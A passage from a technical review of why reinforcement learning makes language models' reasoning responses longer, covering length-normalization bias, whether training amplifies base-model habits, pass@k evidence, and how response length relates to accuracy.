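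This mechanism can't explain every run with PPO. Open-Reasoner-Zero set λ to 1, so the penalty did not fade toward the start of the response, but the model's responses still grew longer. Length normalization in the code may have contributed, or the longer responses may have been more successful.

Fatemi and colleagues also object to Liu and colleagues' argument about GRPO. They correctly point out that a longer response has more terms in the sum as well as a larger denominator, so dividing by length need not make its loss smaller. For example, a thousand terms of −0.001 add up to −1, just as a hundred terms of −0.01 do. But the bias arises because the division weakens the pressure to stop from long failures more than the pressure to continue from short ones, regardless of the size of the loss.

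### Why length normalization can lengthen or shorten responses

The experiments on length normalization seem to contradict each other. Liu and colleagues removed it and got shorter responses. Tang and colleagues compared training with and without it on the 104-billion-parameter Ring model, and found that responses grew much longer without it and stayed the same length with it. This result is why Ring-Zero's second stage uses a different loss from its first.

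*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, argues that length normalization can both limit useful growth in response length and allow useless growth. The model learns too little from good long responses and is penalized too weakly for long, repetitive ones. DAPO instead divides the summed loss by the total number of tokens in the group, as does Magistral. In a group of two responses with 100 and 1,000 tokens, the divisor would be 1,100 for both, so every token would have equal weight.

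The calculation with stopping probabilities suggests how the results fit together. Since GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, it predicts the following:

- Without length normalization, responses grow if the correct ones are longer on average than the wrong ones, as in the idealized update.
- With length normalization, responses grow if the average of 1/L is higher for wrong responses than for correct ones.

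The average of 1/L depends mostly on the shortest responses, because a 200-token response adds five times as much to it as a 1,000-token response. The example groups below each have two correct and two wrong responses, with invented lengths.

| Correct responses (tokens) | Wrong responses (tokens) | Without length normalization | With length normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 200 and 1,000 | shorter | longer |
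| 300 and 1,500 | 500 and 500 | longer | no change |
| 200 and 1,000 | 200 and 1,000 | no change | no change |

If wrong responses are sometimes very short and sometimes very long, length normalization makes responses longer, as Liu and colleagues found. If some correct responses are very long, it limits their growth, as Tang and colleagues found. If correct and wrong responses have the same lengths, it makes no difference, because its effects on the two cancel. Testing this explanation would require the lengths of correct and wrong responses from each run.

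*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* reports a case in which the effects don't cancel. In the same setup, GRPO lengthened the responses of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct while GSPO shortened them, although both algorithms use length normalization. The paper attributes the difference to clipping. GSPO clips whole responses instead of single tokens, so it discards many more tokens, and its clipping limits discard more wrong responses than correct ones. Correct responses then dominate the update, which shortens responses when length normalization is used. The calculation is consistent with this explanation. If the wrong responses in the last row of the table are given half their normal weight, length falls with normalization and stays the same without it.

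The same paper tests a correction that multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the normalization. With the correction, responses on the validation problems averaged 3,940 tokens instead of 2,611 for Qwen2.5-7B-Base, and 11,014 instead of 6,757 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. Accuracy also improved, with the larger model scoring 76.3% on AIME 2025 instead of 59.2%. A bias in the loss can therefore make responses too short as well as needlessly long.

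The paper also claims that, with length normalization, high accuracy leads to shorter responses and low accuracy to longer ones. This doesn't follow when the advantages in each group add up to zero. When a group has few correct responses, each gets a larger advantage, which offsets their small number. Accuracy could still matter if clipping removes correct and incorrect responses at different rates, or in PPO when the value model is slow to predict failure.

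Responses can grow without length normalization. They did so in Ring-Zero's first stage and under Dr. GRPO, neither of which uses it. They also grew in Magistral's training, which gave every token in a group the same weight. Mistral's researchers twice raised the length at which a penalty began, from 16,000 to 24,000 tokens and then to 32,000, to keep length from leveling off.

### Equal credit for useful and useless tokens

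Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that responses grow mainly because GRPO combines equal credit for every token in a response with length normalization. They show that GRPO closely resembles a simpler procedure in which the model writes responses, a checker marks each one correct or wrong, and training makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

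In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on the number game Countdown. When the model was trained only on its correct responses, correct responses stayed roughly the same length. When it was also trained against its wrong responses, correct responses became slightly longer, while wrong ones first became shorter and then much longer. GRPO produced the same pattern.

This shows that learning from failures can lengthen responses, especially wrong ones. The comparison doesn't test the effect of uniform credit, because both versions gave every token in a response equal credit. The model also solved more of the test problems when it learned from both correct and wrong responses (65.9%) than when it learned only from correct ones (53.6%). Setlur and colleagues likewise found that ignoring wrong responses lowered accuracy on Countdown, and they interpreted the longer responses as a sign of search.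 Samineni and colleagues saw a similar change but attributed it to a bias, so we can't tell from longer responses after training on failures which view is right.

Uniform credit doesn't by itself make useless text more common. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time, and half of its correct responses and half of its wrong ones contain a digression. With advantages of +0.6 for correct responses and −0.4 for wrong ones, the average push on the digression is

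$$0.4\times 0.5\times 0.6-0.6\times 0.5\times 0.4=0.$$

If the digression appears in 60% of the correct responses and 40% of the wrong ones, the result is +0.048, and the digression becomes more common. This can happen even if it didn't help with any answer, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever is more common in correct responses. The digression may just be part of a careful style of writing that also includes useful checks.

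Such a habit can persist after it is no longer connected with success. Once correct and wrong responses contain the digression equally often, the average push is zero again, and nothing in the reward removes it. Some researchers call what remains vestigial reasoning, after organs that a species keeps though they have lost their function. Vestigial reasoning may also include steps that were useful at first but are no longer needed, because the model has learned to reach the answer without writing them down.

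Tang and colleagues report something similar, which they call length inertia. They found that responses to simple questions that the model answered correctly at the first attempt kept getting longer during training. They explain this as a shortcut in which the model writes more tokens to collect more reward. But the reward was for the response as a whole, so extra tokens could not add to it. Questions that the model always answers correctly contribute no reward signal, so any growth on them must come mostly from updates on other problems. Part of the trend may come from the choice of questions, since the model answers harder ones at the first attempt as it improves.

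A habit such as checking can therefore help a model search for the answer to one problem but only add unnecessary text on another. Rewarding correct answers does little to reduce this text unless it causes mistakes or pushes the response past the length cap, which is one reason developers add length penalties.

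## The view that reinforcement learning amplifies reasoning the base model already had

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already samples at least occasionally. Some researchers conclude that training makes long, self-checking responses more frequent rather than creating them. On this view, the base model learned habits such as checking from its pretraining text, and responses get longer because those that show these habits receive more reward. This view concerns where the habits come from, so it can be true whether or not the extra tokens are useful.

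### Reflection in base models

Liu and colleagues looked for reflection in the responses of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting model for R1-Zero, and several other base models. They asked each model 500 questions from the MATH benchmark and counted a response as reflective only if both a keyword search and GPT-4o-mini identified reflection in it. Their keyword list omits "wait", which is on DeepSeek's list, because the word often appeared in responses without real reflection.

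Nearly all the base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, showed self-reflection in their responses to some of the questions. In a response about Pascal's triangle, DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. So the self-reflection in R1-Zero's "aha moment" existed before reinforcement learning, although R1-Zero reflected more often.

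The phrases models use when they question their own reasoning suggest that they learned this behavior in pretraining. Qwen models tend to write "double-check" or "re-evaluate", while Llama models often write "think again", and Liu and colleagues suspect that differences in pretraining data explain this. Yeo and colleagues searched OpenWebMath, a collection of web pages often used in pretraining, for phrases typical of aha moments. They found many matches in forum threads where several people suggest approaches, notice errors and start again. Such threads are common in the collection, so the matches are only suggestive. The trillion-parameter Ring-Zero model sometimes wrote that it might be having a "brain fart" when it doubted a step, which Tang and colleagues also trace to online discussions.

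Reflection did not reliably make R1-Zero more accurate. Liu and colleagues took the questions on which it reflected at least once in eight tries, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of these questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate than the others. As in d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's comparison, this may be partly because the model reflected mainly when a response was already going badly. The comparison also can't show whether reflection helped during training, for example by leading the model to try more approaches.

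### What amplification implies for length

The idealized update described earlier has a simple solution. After training for time t, the probability of each response is

$$\pi_t(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{tR(y)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base model. If the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, training multiplies all the correct responses to a problem by the same factor. The wrong responses fade away and the correct ones keep their original proportions. Average length therefore settles at the average length of the base model's correct responses.

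This may not be much of an increase. Suppose 2% of the base model's responses to a problem include checking, average 2,000 tokens and are correct 60% of the time. The other 98% average 500 tokens and are correct 20% of the time. The overall average is 530 tokens. After unlimited training it is

$$\frac{0.012\times 2000+0.196\times 500}{0.012+0.196}\approx 587,$$

because most of the base model's correct responses were short ones.

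If training can instead change only how often the model checks its work, and not which particular responses it gives, checking eventually spreads to every response because it succeeds more often, and average length rises to 2,000 tokens. The rise would look sudden because average length increases by only 120 tokens while checking spreads from 2% to 10% of responses, then by 600 tokens over the next, slightly longer period, while it spreads to 50%. A habit can therefore seem to appear in the middle of training even though the model had it from the start.

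Real training probably does some of both, since a network shares its parameters across problems but can also learn particular solutions. Amplifying the base model's usual solutions can't fully explain R1-Zero's responses. On the 500 MATH questions, Liu and colleagues found that correct responses averaged 621 characters for DeepSeek-V3-Base and 4,965 for R1-Zero. Some of this gap arises because R1-Zero also solved harder questions, which need more text, but even the base model's wrong responses averaged only 1,039 characters. Training must have amplified rare long responses or taught the model to repeat its habits more often within one response.

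### Teaching Llama to check its work

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested whether a model needs these habits before reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with PPO for 250 steps on the number game Countdown. Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60% accuracy, compared with 30% for Llama.

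The researchers counted four habits in the responses: verifying results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. During training, Qwen's accuracy rose along with its verification and backtracking, while Llama showed little of either.

They then fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to show particular habits. After fine-tuning on examples with backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen under the same reinforcement learning, and sometimes more. When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two.

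Fine-tuning also changed the length of Llama's responses, so the researchers needed to separate the effect of the habits from that of the additional tokens. They fine-tuned another copy of Llama on examples of the same length that contained only placeholder tokens. After reinforcement learning, this version reached only about 30–35%, roughly the same as ordinary Llama. Examples with the right habits but wrong answers worked as well as examples with correct answers.

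This is good evidence that longer responses need useful content to improve accuracy. It is less clear that the habits alone made the difference, because even a wrong Countdown solution shows how to combine numbers and compare the result with the target. In a further experiment that partly addresses this, Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of general mathematical text, selected for the four habits and rewritten as questions with worked answers. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen, while a version trained on similar text with few of the habits improved little.

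Llama did not develop the habits on its own, which supports the amplification view. But its run lasted only 250 steps, and R1-Zero rarely wrote "wait" before step 4,000. Length may also stop tracking the habits as training continues. Late in training, Qwen stopped commenting on whether each attempt was too high or too low and tried one combination after another, a form of search that a count of reflective words would not have detected.

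### When training does not lengthen responses

Reinforcement learning does not always amplify the reasoning habits a base model already has. Yeo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PPO on about 8,000 MATH problems, with a cap of 4,096 tokens. Its score rose from 52.0% to 77.4% on MATH-500 and from 13.3% to 23.3% on AIME 2024, but words such as "recheck", "retry" and "alternatively" became no more common.

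Response length fell at first and then rose, but never exceeded its starting level. While length was rising, the model was also becoming more similar to the base model. Yeo and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the base model was pulling responses back toward their original length. Viewed alone, the rise could look like the growth seen in R1-Zero.

They suggest two reasons why this model didn't behave like R1-Zero. With seven billion parameters, it may be too small to develop complex habits quickly, and its earlier training may have included too many short solutions to similar problems. The Ring-Zero results fit the first explanation. Tang and colleagues needed a specially designed reward to get their 104-billion-parameter model to check its work, while the trillion-parameter model began doing so without one.

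In another experiment, Yeo and colleagues found that the gain from reinforcement learning depended on what the model could already do. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on either long or short chains of thought, then applied reinforcement learning with the same length-dependent reward. This second step added more than three points on MATH-500 after training on long chains, but almost nothing after training on short ones.

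### The pass@k argument

The best-known case for amplification comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025). *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* compares the pass@k of base models with that of their trained versions to see which problems each can solve at all. If training taught a model to solve new problems, the trained model should stay ahead however many attempts both models make. If the base model catches up, training has mainly made solutions that were already within its reach more likely.

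Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while lowering its chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 30% to 80% but lowers it on another from 0.5% to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 15% to 40%. With 256 attempts, the model almost certainly solves the first problem both before and after training, but its chance of solving the second falls from 72% to 23%, so average pass@256 falls from 86% to 61%.

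Yue and colleagues found this pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from a benchmark called Omni-MATH.

| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | Held-out problems: pass@1 | Held-out problems: pass@256 | MATH500: pass@1 | MATH500: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
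| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The pattern was much the same for other models and for tasks in programming and visual mathematics. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and a trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In programming, though, a trained model solved one problem that its starting model had missed.

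The idealized update raises the success rate on every problem the model ever solves, so it would not narrow the range of problems the model can solve in this way, but actual training learns from small samples. If a model solves a problem 0.5% of the time and writes eight responses to it, there is a 96% chance that all eight are wrong and the model learns nothing from the problem. Updates on easier problems may also make the rare solution even rarer. Yue and colleagues also found that trained models give less varied responses, but making their sampling more random did not close the gap.

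### Lucky guesses and unlikely lengths

With hundreds of attempts, a base model may guess some answers correctly. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought that led to correct answers on problems a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 such grade-school problems. It also had one for five of six such AIME problems, after the researchers excluded problems that were easy to guess and one unclear case.

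However, judging validity is difficult. One AIME problem asks how many residents own all four of a list of items. In the solution that the paper prints as correct, the base model notices an impossible result, starts again, fails, tries another approach and reaches the right answer of 73. It uses the right formula but makes two arithmetic errors of 100 that cancel out. The example still shows that a base model can keep trying after a failed check, even if it doesn't check its work very well. The solution is about a thousand tokens long, and is one of the long, reflective responses that Yue and colleagues found among the base model's correct answers to the hardest AIME problems.

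Yue and colleagues also offer evidence from perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text's tokens are on average under a given model. For two AIME problems, the trained model's responses had perplexities under the base model as low as those of the responses the base model tends to write. They conclude that the base model could have written the trained model's responses.

Two problems are a small sample, and perplexity is a poor guide to how long a response the base model would write. If a 5,000-token response has ten points at which the base model would stop with 90% probability, the chance of it continuing past all ten is one in ten billion. Yet these ten choices raise the response's perplexity by less than 0.5%, because perplexity averages over all 5,000 tokens. A long response can therefore have low perplexity under the base model even if the model would almost never write one that long.

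### Does training ever widen what a model can solve?

Since one correct answer among 256 is hard to pick out, a large gain in pass@1 may well be worth a small loss in pass@256. Yue and colleagues use the measure only to find the limits of what a model can solve, and they leave open whether much more training would take a model past them. The debate has continued, and the title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) is a direct reply to the title of their paper.

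Ring-Zero provides evidence from a much larger run. Early in training, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. Tang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning first lets the model solve new problems, a phase they call discovery, and then makes its solutions more reliable, which they call sharpening.

The paper uses "discovery" to mean unlocking dormant abilities, since it also describes pretrained knowledge as a "rigid upper bound". Part of the early rise in pass@1024 may also come from the model learning to finish responses in the required format. Responses kept getting longer after pass@1024 levelled off, so the later growth in length seems to have accompanied more reliable answers rather than solutions to new kinds of problems. But pass@1024 would also level off if the model had already solved nearly every problem on the test.

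These results may differ from Yue and colleagues' because the base models differ. Tang and colleagues say their base model rarely wrote out its reasoning step by step, so training had much ability to bring out. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5 models had already seen many questions paired with answers in pretraining, because the math versions scored best without any prompt template.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled what the base model had learned before reinforcement learning. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems that take two to ten arithmetic operations. They then applied GRPO on problems of different difficulty and measured pass@128, counting a solution only if every step was correct.

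On problems with two to ten operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. On harder problems, it also raised pass@128, by up to 42 points, when models trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved, was less effective. Models trained on the 11-to-14 range also improved on problems with 15 to 20 operations. These problems take more steps than any in their training data, so the models had learned to write longer solutions by combining steps they already knew.

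The models first needed to learn the basic steps in pretraining. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how often pretraining included simple problems from a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When these problems made up none of the data, or only 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skills to that setting. When they made up 1%, it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations.

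Zhang and colleagues also tested mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model continues to predict text but on data closer to the target problems. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning scored 10.8 points higher on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. They suggest that mid-training may explain why Qwen models respond so well to reinforcement learning.

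Their results help explain why other studies disagree. According to their review, studies that found no new abilities mostly used mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers well, while studies that did find them used artificial tasks on which the base model was weak. The models and problems in their study are very simple, so thresholds such as the 1% may not carry over to large models.

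### Where amplification and learned search differ

The amplification view is compatible with a modest version of the search view, in which the base model sometimes checks and retries, and training makes it keep trying for longer. In the earlier retrying example, training could halve the chance of giving up without teaching the model anything new. Gandhi and colleagues' experiment with Llama closely resembles the one in which Setlur and colleagues taught a model to verify multiplications, and both results fit either view.

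If reinforcement learning only amplifies existing reasoning, a base model that never checks its work should keep giving short responses until it is taught to check, whereas if reinforcement learning can discover search, the responses should eventually grow without that teaching. The experiments with Llama support amplification, at least for short runs. But a model can have a habit that was absent from its training data. Mirtaheri and colleagues' small transformers, for example, sometimes backtracked after training only on direct paths.

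The two descriptions also differ on how far length can grow. If training only amplifies existing responses, the average length can't exceed that of the longest responses the base model produces with any real frequency. If training teaches a procedure, the model can repeat its steps for as long as the problem requires and the cap allows. The eightfold growth in the length of R1-Zero's correct responses fits the second description better, although length normalization may account for some of it.

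If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, the base model should solve the same problems given enough attempts. If it teaches sequential search, one long response should solve some problems that no realistic number of short ones can. Yue and colleagues' results support the amplification view on ordinary benchmarks. But those benchmarks may contain few problems that require a long series of dependent steps, and Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could extend the range of such problems a model can solve.

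## Are longer responses more often correct?

Later versions of a model often write longer responses and score higher than earlier ones, but within a single version, longer responses are usually less likely to be correct. This is partly because hard problems lead to longer responses, but the pattern mostly persists when researchers compare responses to the same problem.

### Moving a model's weights along its training path

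The most elaborate evidence across checkpoints comes from Mistral. Its researchers studied a run in which they had trained a model with 24 billion parameters by reinforcement learning alone. As *Magistral* describes, they did not stop at plotting the saved checkpoints, but built new models close to the final one:

1. They treated the weights of each checkpoint as a point in a space with one dimension per weight.
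2. They used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which these points varied most.
3. They shifted the final model's weights by different amounts along the two directions, which gave a grid of models that training had never produced.
4. Each new model answered 512 prompts 16 times, and the researchers recorded the average reward and average length of the 8,192 responses.

Along one direction, length and reward rose together until responses ran into the length penalty and the cap. The researchers then left the penalty out of the reward and looked at the models whose responses averaged between 1,500 and 8,000 tokens. The reward R rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the average length L:

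$$R(L)=a+b\ln L.$$

Under such a law, each doubling of length adds the same amount, $b\ln 2$, to the reward. Going from 1,500 to 3,000 tokens therefore raises the reward as much as going from 4,000 to 8,000, which takes 4,000 extra tokens instead of 1,500. One more token adds roughly $b/L$, so a token added at 8,000 raises the reward about a fifth as much as one added at 1,500. The fitted range covers only 2.4 doublings, and the law must fail at some length because the reward has a maximum.

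The experiment doesn't establish the Mistral researchers' conclusion that longer responses are the main resource behind the model's improvement, because shifting the weights changes more than length. The direction in which the weights vary most during a run is probably close to the line from the starting weights to the final ones. Moving back along that line partly undoes everything the model learned, including any improvement in its algebra or choice of method. It may also undo the habit of answering in the required format, without which a response scored zero. Reward and length would then fall together even if the extra tokens had contributed nothing.

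Suppose training raises a model's response length from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens and its accuracy from 40% to 50%. If the earlier version would have gained only three points from writing 4,000 tokens, the other seven come from better reasoning per token. Mistral's method would still give ten points per doubling. Mistral's result is consistent with the search view, but also with any account in which the model improves while something else lengthens its responses.

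### Correct and wrong responses pooled across problems

Within a single model, correct responses are usually shorter than wrong ones. Fatemi and colleagues sampled responses from four models and compared the average lengths of the correct and wrong ones. The first two models in the table had learned to write long chains of thought by imitating DeepSeek-R1, while the other two write short ones.

| Model | MATH-500: correct / wrong (tokens) | AIME 2024: correct / wrong (tokens) | MMLU-STEM: correct / wrong (tokens) |
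|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,518 / 11,519 | 7,462 / 14,269 | 1,577 / 3,431 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,204 / 10,436 | 6,953 / 14,576 | 818 / 1,377 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 477 / 815 | 779 / 989 | 382 / 460 |
| Phi-4 | 529 / 1,107 | 932 / 1,333 | 383 / 406 |

Wrong responses were longer in all twelve comparisons, ranging from 6% longer to more than three times as long. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that long responses often fail because they reach dead ends, points from which a correct answer is unlikely. They say these often appear as endless repetition or a complete detour. Writing more can help the model find a solution when the risk of a dead end is low, but when the risk is high, it gives the model more chances to get stuck.

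However, the averages combine all the problems in a benchmark, so differences in difficulty alone could explain them. The figures for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME come from 64 correct and 56 wrong responses. The invented example below uses the same counts, split between easier and harder problems.

| Problems | Correct responses | Average length of correct responses | Wrong responses | Average length of wrong responses |
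|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 55 | 5,500 | 5 | 4,500 |
| Harder | 9 | 16,500 | 51 | 15,500 |
| All | 64 | 7,047 | 56 | 14,518 |

Correct responses are 1,000 tokens longer than wrong ones on both the easier and the harder problems. Yet when all the problems are combined, correct responses appear to be less than half as long as wrong ones, almost exactly as in the real data. This happens because most of the wrong responses come from the harder problems, where responses are longer.

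Several other studies share this weakness. For both models they tested, Su and colleagues found that wrong responses to MATH problems averaged more than 6,000 tokens and correct ones fewer than 3,000. They leave open whether the models write more because they recognize that a problem is hard or whether the length itself introduces errors.

A cap on length can also make longer responses look less accurate, since cut-off responses count as wrong. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that responses close to the 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong on six mathematics benchmarks. But even among responses that finished well below the limit, longer ones were more often wrong. The trend was stronger in models trained with reinforcement learning than in models trained by imitation. This could be because reinforcement learning penalizes long wrong responses too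 little, as Liu and colleagues argue, or because it teaches models to keep trying on problems they cannot solve.

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reduces both problems by excluding unfinished responses and grouping the questions by difficulty. Harder questions took more tokens, but within each group the correct responses were typically shorter than the wrong ones. Difficulty must still vary within each group, though less than across a whole benchmark.

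### A run in which wrong responses grew much longer

Most of these studies measure finished models, but *Residual Advantage* (Chen and Pang, 2026) plots the lengths of correct and wrong responses during a training run. Chen and Pang trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and capped responses at 12,000 tokens. A larger model's predictions helped determine how the algorithm divided credit among the tokens of a response. The average correct response grew longer but stayed below about 4,000 tokens, while the average wrong response grew much more and later varied mostly between 9,000 and 12,000.

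Training with this method also raised accuracy on MATH-500, from 51.8% for the base model to an average of 79.8% over three runs. Responses of both kinds became longer as accuracy improved, but at any late point in training the long responses were mostly wrong. In the same run, length was therefore positively correlated with accuracy across checkpoints and negatively correlated with it among the responses at a late checkpoint.

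Three features of the set-up probably contributed to the gap. The model wrote only one response to each problem in a batch, so the correct and wrong responses belong to different problems. As the model learned to solve the easier ones, the wrong responses came increasingly from the hard ones. The cap mattered too. If the wrong responses that ended by themselves averaged 4,000 tokens, an overall average of 10,000 would mean that

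$$\frac{10{,}000-4{,}000}{12{,}000-4{,}000}=75\%$$

of the wrong responses had reached the cap.

The third feature is the reward, which fell for correct responses with every token beyond 8,000 but was zero for wrong responses of any length. Chen and Pang note that the reward therefore did nothing to keep wrong responses from growing longer. Length normalization can't be responsible, because the algorithm weighted every token in a batch equally instead of dividing by the length of each response.

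This run is good evidence that much of the added length can come from incorrect responses. It is weaker evidence about why, because with such a reward, a model that has not found an answer loses no reward by continuing to the length cap. A model that had learned to search would therefore also write long incorrect responses. The curves also come from a single run.

### Several responses to the same problem

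Comparing responses to the same problem removes the effect of difficulty. The comparison requires problems that a model solves sometimes but not always, since other problems yield only correct or only wrong responses. *ShorterBetter* used 150 problems from five mathematics benchmarks, sampled ten responses to each, and kept the problems with mixed results. In Fatemi and colleagues' table, wrong responses were longer than correct responses to the same problem by an average of 5,910 tokens for the 7B model and 5,541 tokens for the 1.5B model.

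The pooled gap for the 7B model was 7,623 tokens on AIME and 7,232 on MATH-500. The problems differ, so one can't simply subtract these figures, but a gap of nearly 6,000 tokens on the same problem suggests that difficulty explains only a minor part of the pooled gap. The invented example shows the effect difficulty could have on its own, but it doesn't seem to describe these two models.

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) made the same kind of comparison with ten models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two open models from OpenAI. Each model wrote 16 responses to each of 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 difficult science questions. The researchers took the length of each response and subtracted the average length of that model's responses to the same question. They did the same with correctness, scored as 1 or 0, and then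 correlated the two differences. A response 1,000 characters longer than average therefore counts the same whether the average for that question is 3,000 characters or 12,000.

For most models, shorter responses were more often correct in both mathematics and science. This pattern was most consistent on the harder mathematics problems. Results on the easier ones were mixed, and some DeepSeek models occasionally did better with longer responses.

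This correlation has the same sign as the covariance in the idealized update, averaged over the questions, so under that update, further training on these questions would shorten the models' responses. This makes it harder to argue that responses became long because longer ones earned more reward. But the models had already finished training, and the sign may have been different while their responses were growing. There is little evidence from before training. Liu and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek-V3-Base show that wrong responses were longer than correct ones there too, but the figures pool problems of different difficulty.

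### What long wrong responses contain

Feng and colleagues suspected that length is only a proxy for something else. They had a model label each passage of a chain of thought as either making progress or reviewing earlier work. Responses with a larger share of review were less often correct for most models, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite in mathematics. The result for most models fits poorly with a simple version of the search view, in which more checking leads to better answers.

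They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each chain of thought into a graph of steps and mark the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. The share of such steps, which they call the failed-step fraction, predicted wrong answers better than length or the share of review did. It correlated significantly with accuracy for all ten models on both sets of questions. When the researchers sampled 64 responses per problem on AIME 2025 and kept the one with the lowest fraction, accuracy rose by up to 10%, a larger gain than they got by choosing on length.

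The labelling model's input was the whole response, including the final answer. Its instructions were to mark abandoned attempts, not errors, but it could sometimes detect a wrong answer, which may have influenced its labels.

A high failed-step fraction in wrong responses does not by itself show that searching does harm, because the retrying model described earlier produces the same pattern even though every further attempt improves its chances. If it succeeds on its fourth attempt, 75% of its attempts have failed, and if it never succeeds, 100% have. Wrong responses contain more failed attempts because the model keeps going only when it fails.

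### A peak at moderate length

The relation between length and accuracy may also be curved. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tests this on responses to AIME 2024. It rescales the response lengths for each problem from 0 (shortest) to 1 (longest), then averages accuracy at each point on the scale. For DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell. Correct responses were shorter than wrong ones on average, even though accuracy rose with length among the shorter responses.

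*To Think or Not to Think* reports a similar peak for three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. It groups problems by how often the model solves them. On problems solved 25% to 75% of the time, accuracy was highest when a response was about as long as the average correct response to that problem, or slightly shorter. Accuracy was high at nearly every length on easier problems and low at every length on harder ones.

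Part of this peak comes from how the researchers measured length. They counted how many standard deviations each response was from the average length of the correct responses to the same problem. If a problem has only two correct responses, both are one standard deviation from that average, whatever their lengths, while wrong responses can be any distance from it. Responses far from the average are therefore mostly wrong, even if length has nothing to do with accuracy. This effect shrinks as the number of correct responses grows. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* uses a scale based on all the responses to a problem, so it doesn't favour the correct ones in this way.

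Another reason the lines for easy and hard problems are flat is that accuracy on them has little room to vary, as when a model solves a group of problems less than 25% of the time. This helps reconcile the result with Feng and colleagues' finding of stronger correlations on harder problems. They used difficulty levels assigned by people, and problems that people find hard may be the ones a strong model solves about half the time.

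### Longer responses to harder problems

If a model has learned to search, it should write more when a problem needs more attempts. DeepSeek tested this with R1, the successor to R1-Zero that also learned from examples of reasoning, on 366 problems from 2024 competitions. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model solved 61.8% of the problems and used 8,793 tokens on average. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. For a question like 1+1, it used fewer than 100.

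DeepSeek concludes that the model adapts its computation to the difficulty of the problem. The curve shows tokens spent on reaching correct answers, so failures that run until the cap probably don't explain the whole increase. This favours the search view over an account in which training adds the same amount of text to every response. Token use increases by a factor of about two and a half, which is the direction expected under the search view but a smaller change than in the idealized example, where a model needed 1.1 attempts on easy problems and ten on hard ones.

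However, DeepSeek measured difficulty by how often R1 itself solved a problem, so the longest lengths are based on the few correct answers to problems it usually failed. DeepSeek also smoothed the curve. More importantly, a harder problem may need a longer solution even if the model makes no detours, and a model without any reinforcement learning might show a similar slope. Showing that training taught the model to adapt would require the same curve from before training.

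DeepSeek also compares R1 with GPT-4o, which averaged 711 tokens on the same problems and solved 24.7%. But models can also solve the same problems with very different numbers of tokens. Tang and colleagues found that on the AIME problems that the trained Ring-Zero model and four other strong models all solved, Ring-Zero averaged 6,368 tokens, less than half as many as any of the others. The number of tokens a model uses therefore depends on its training as well as on the problem.

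### Growth on problems the model already solves

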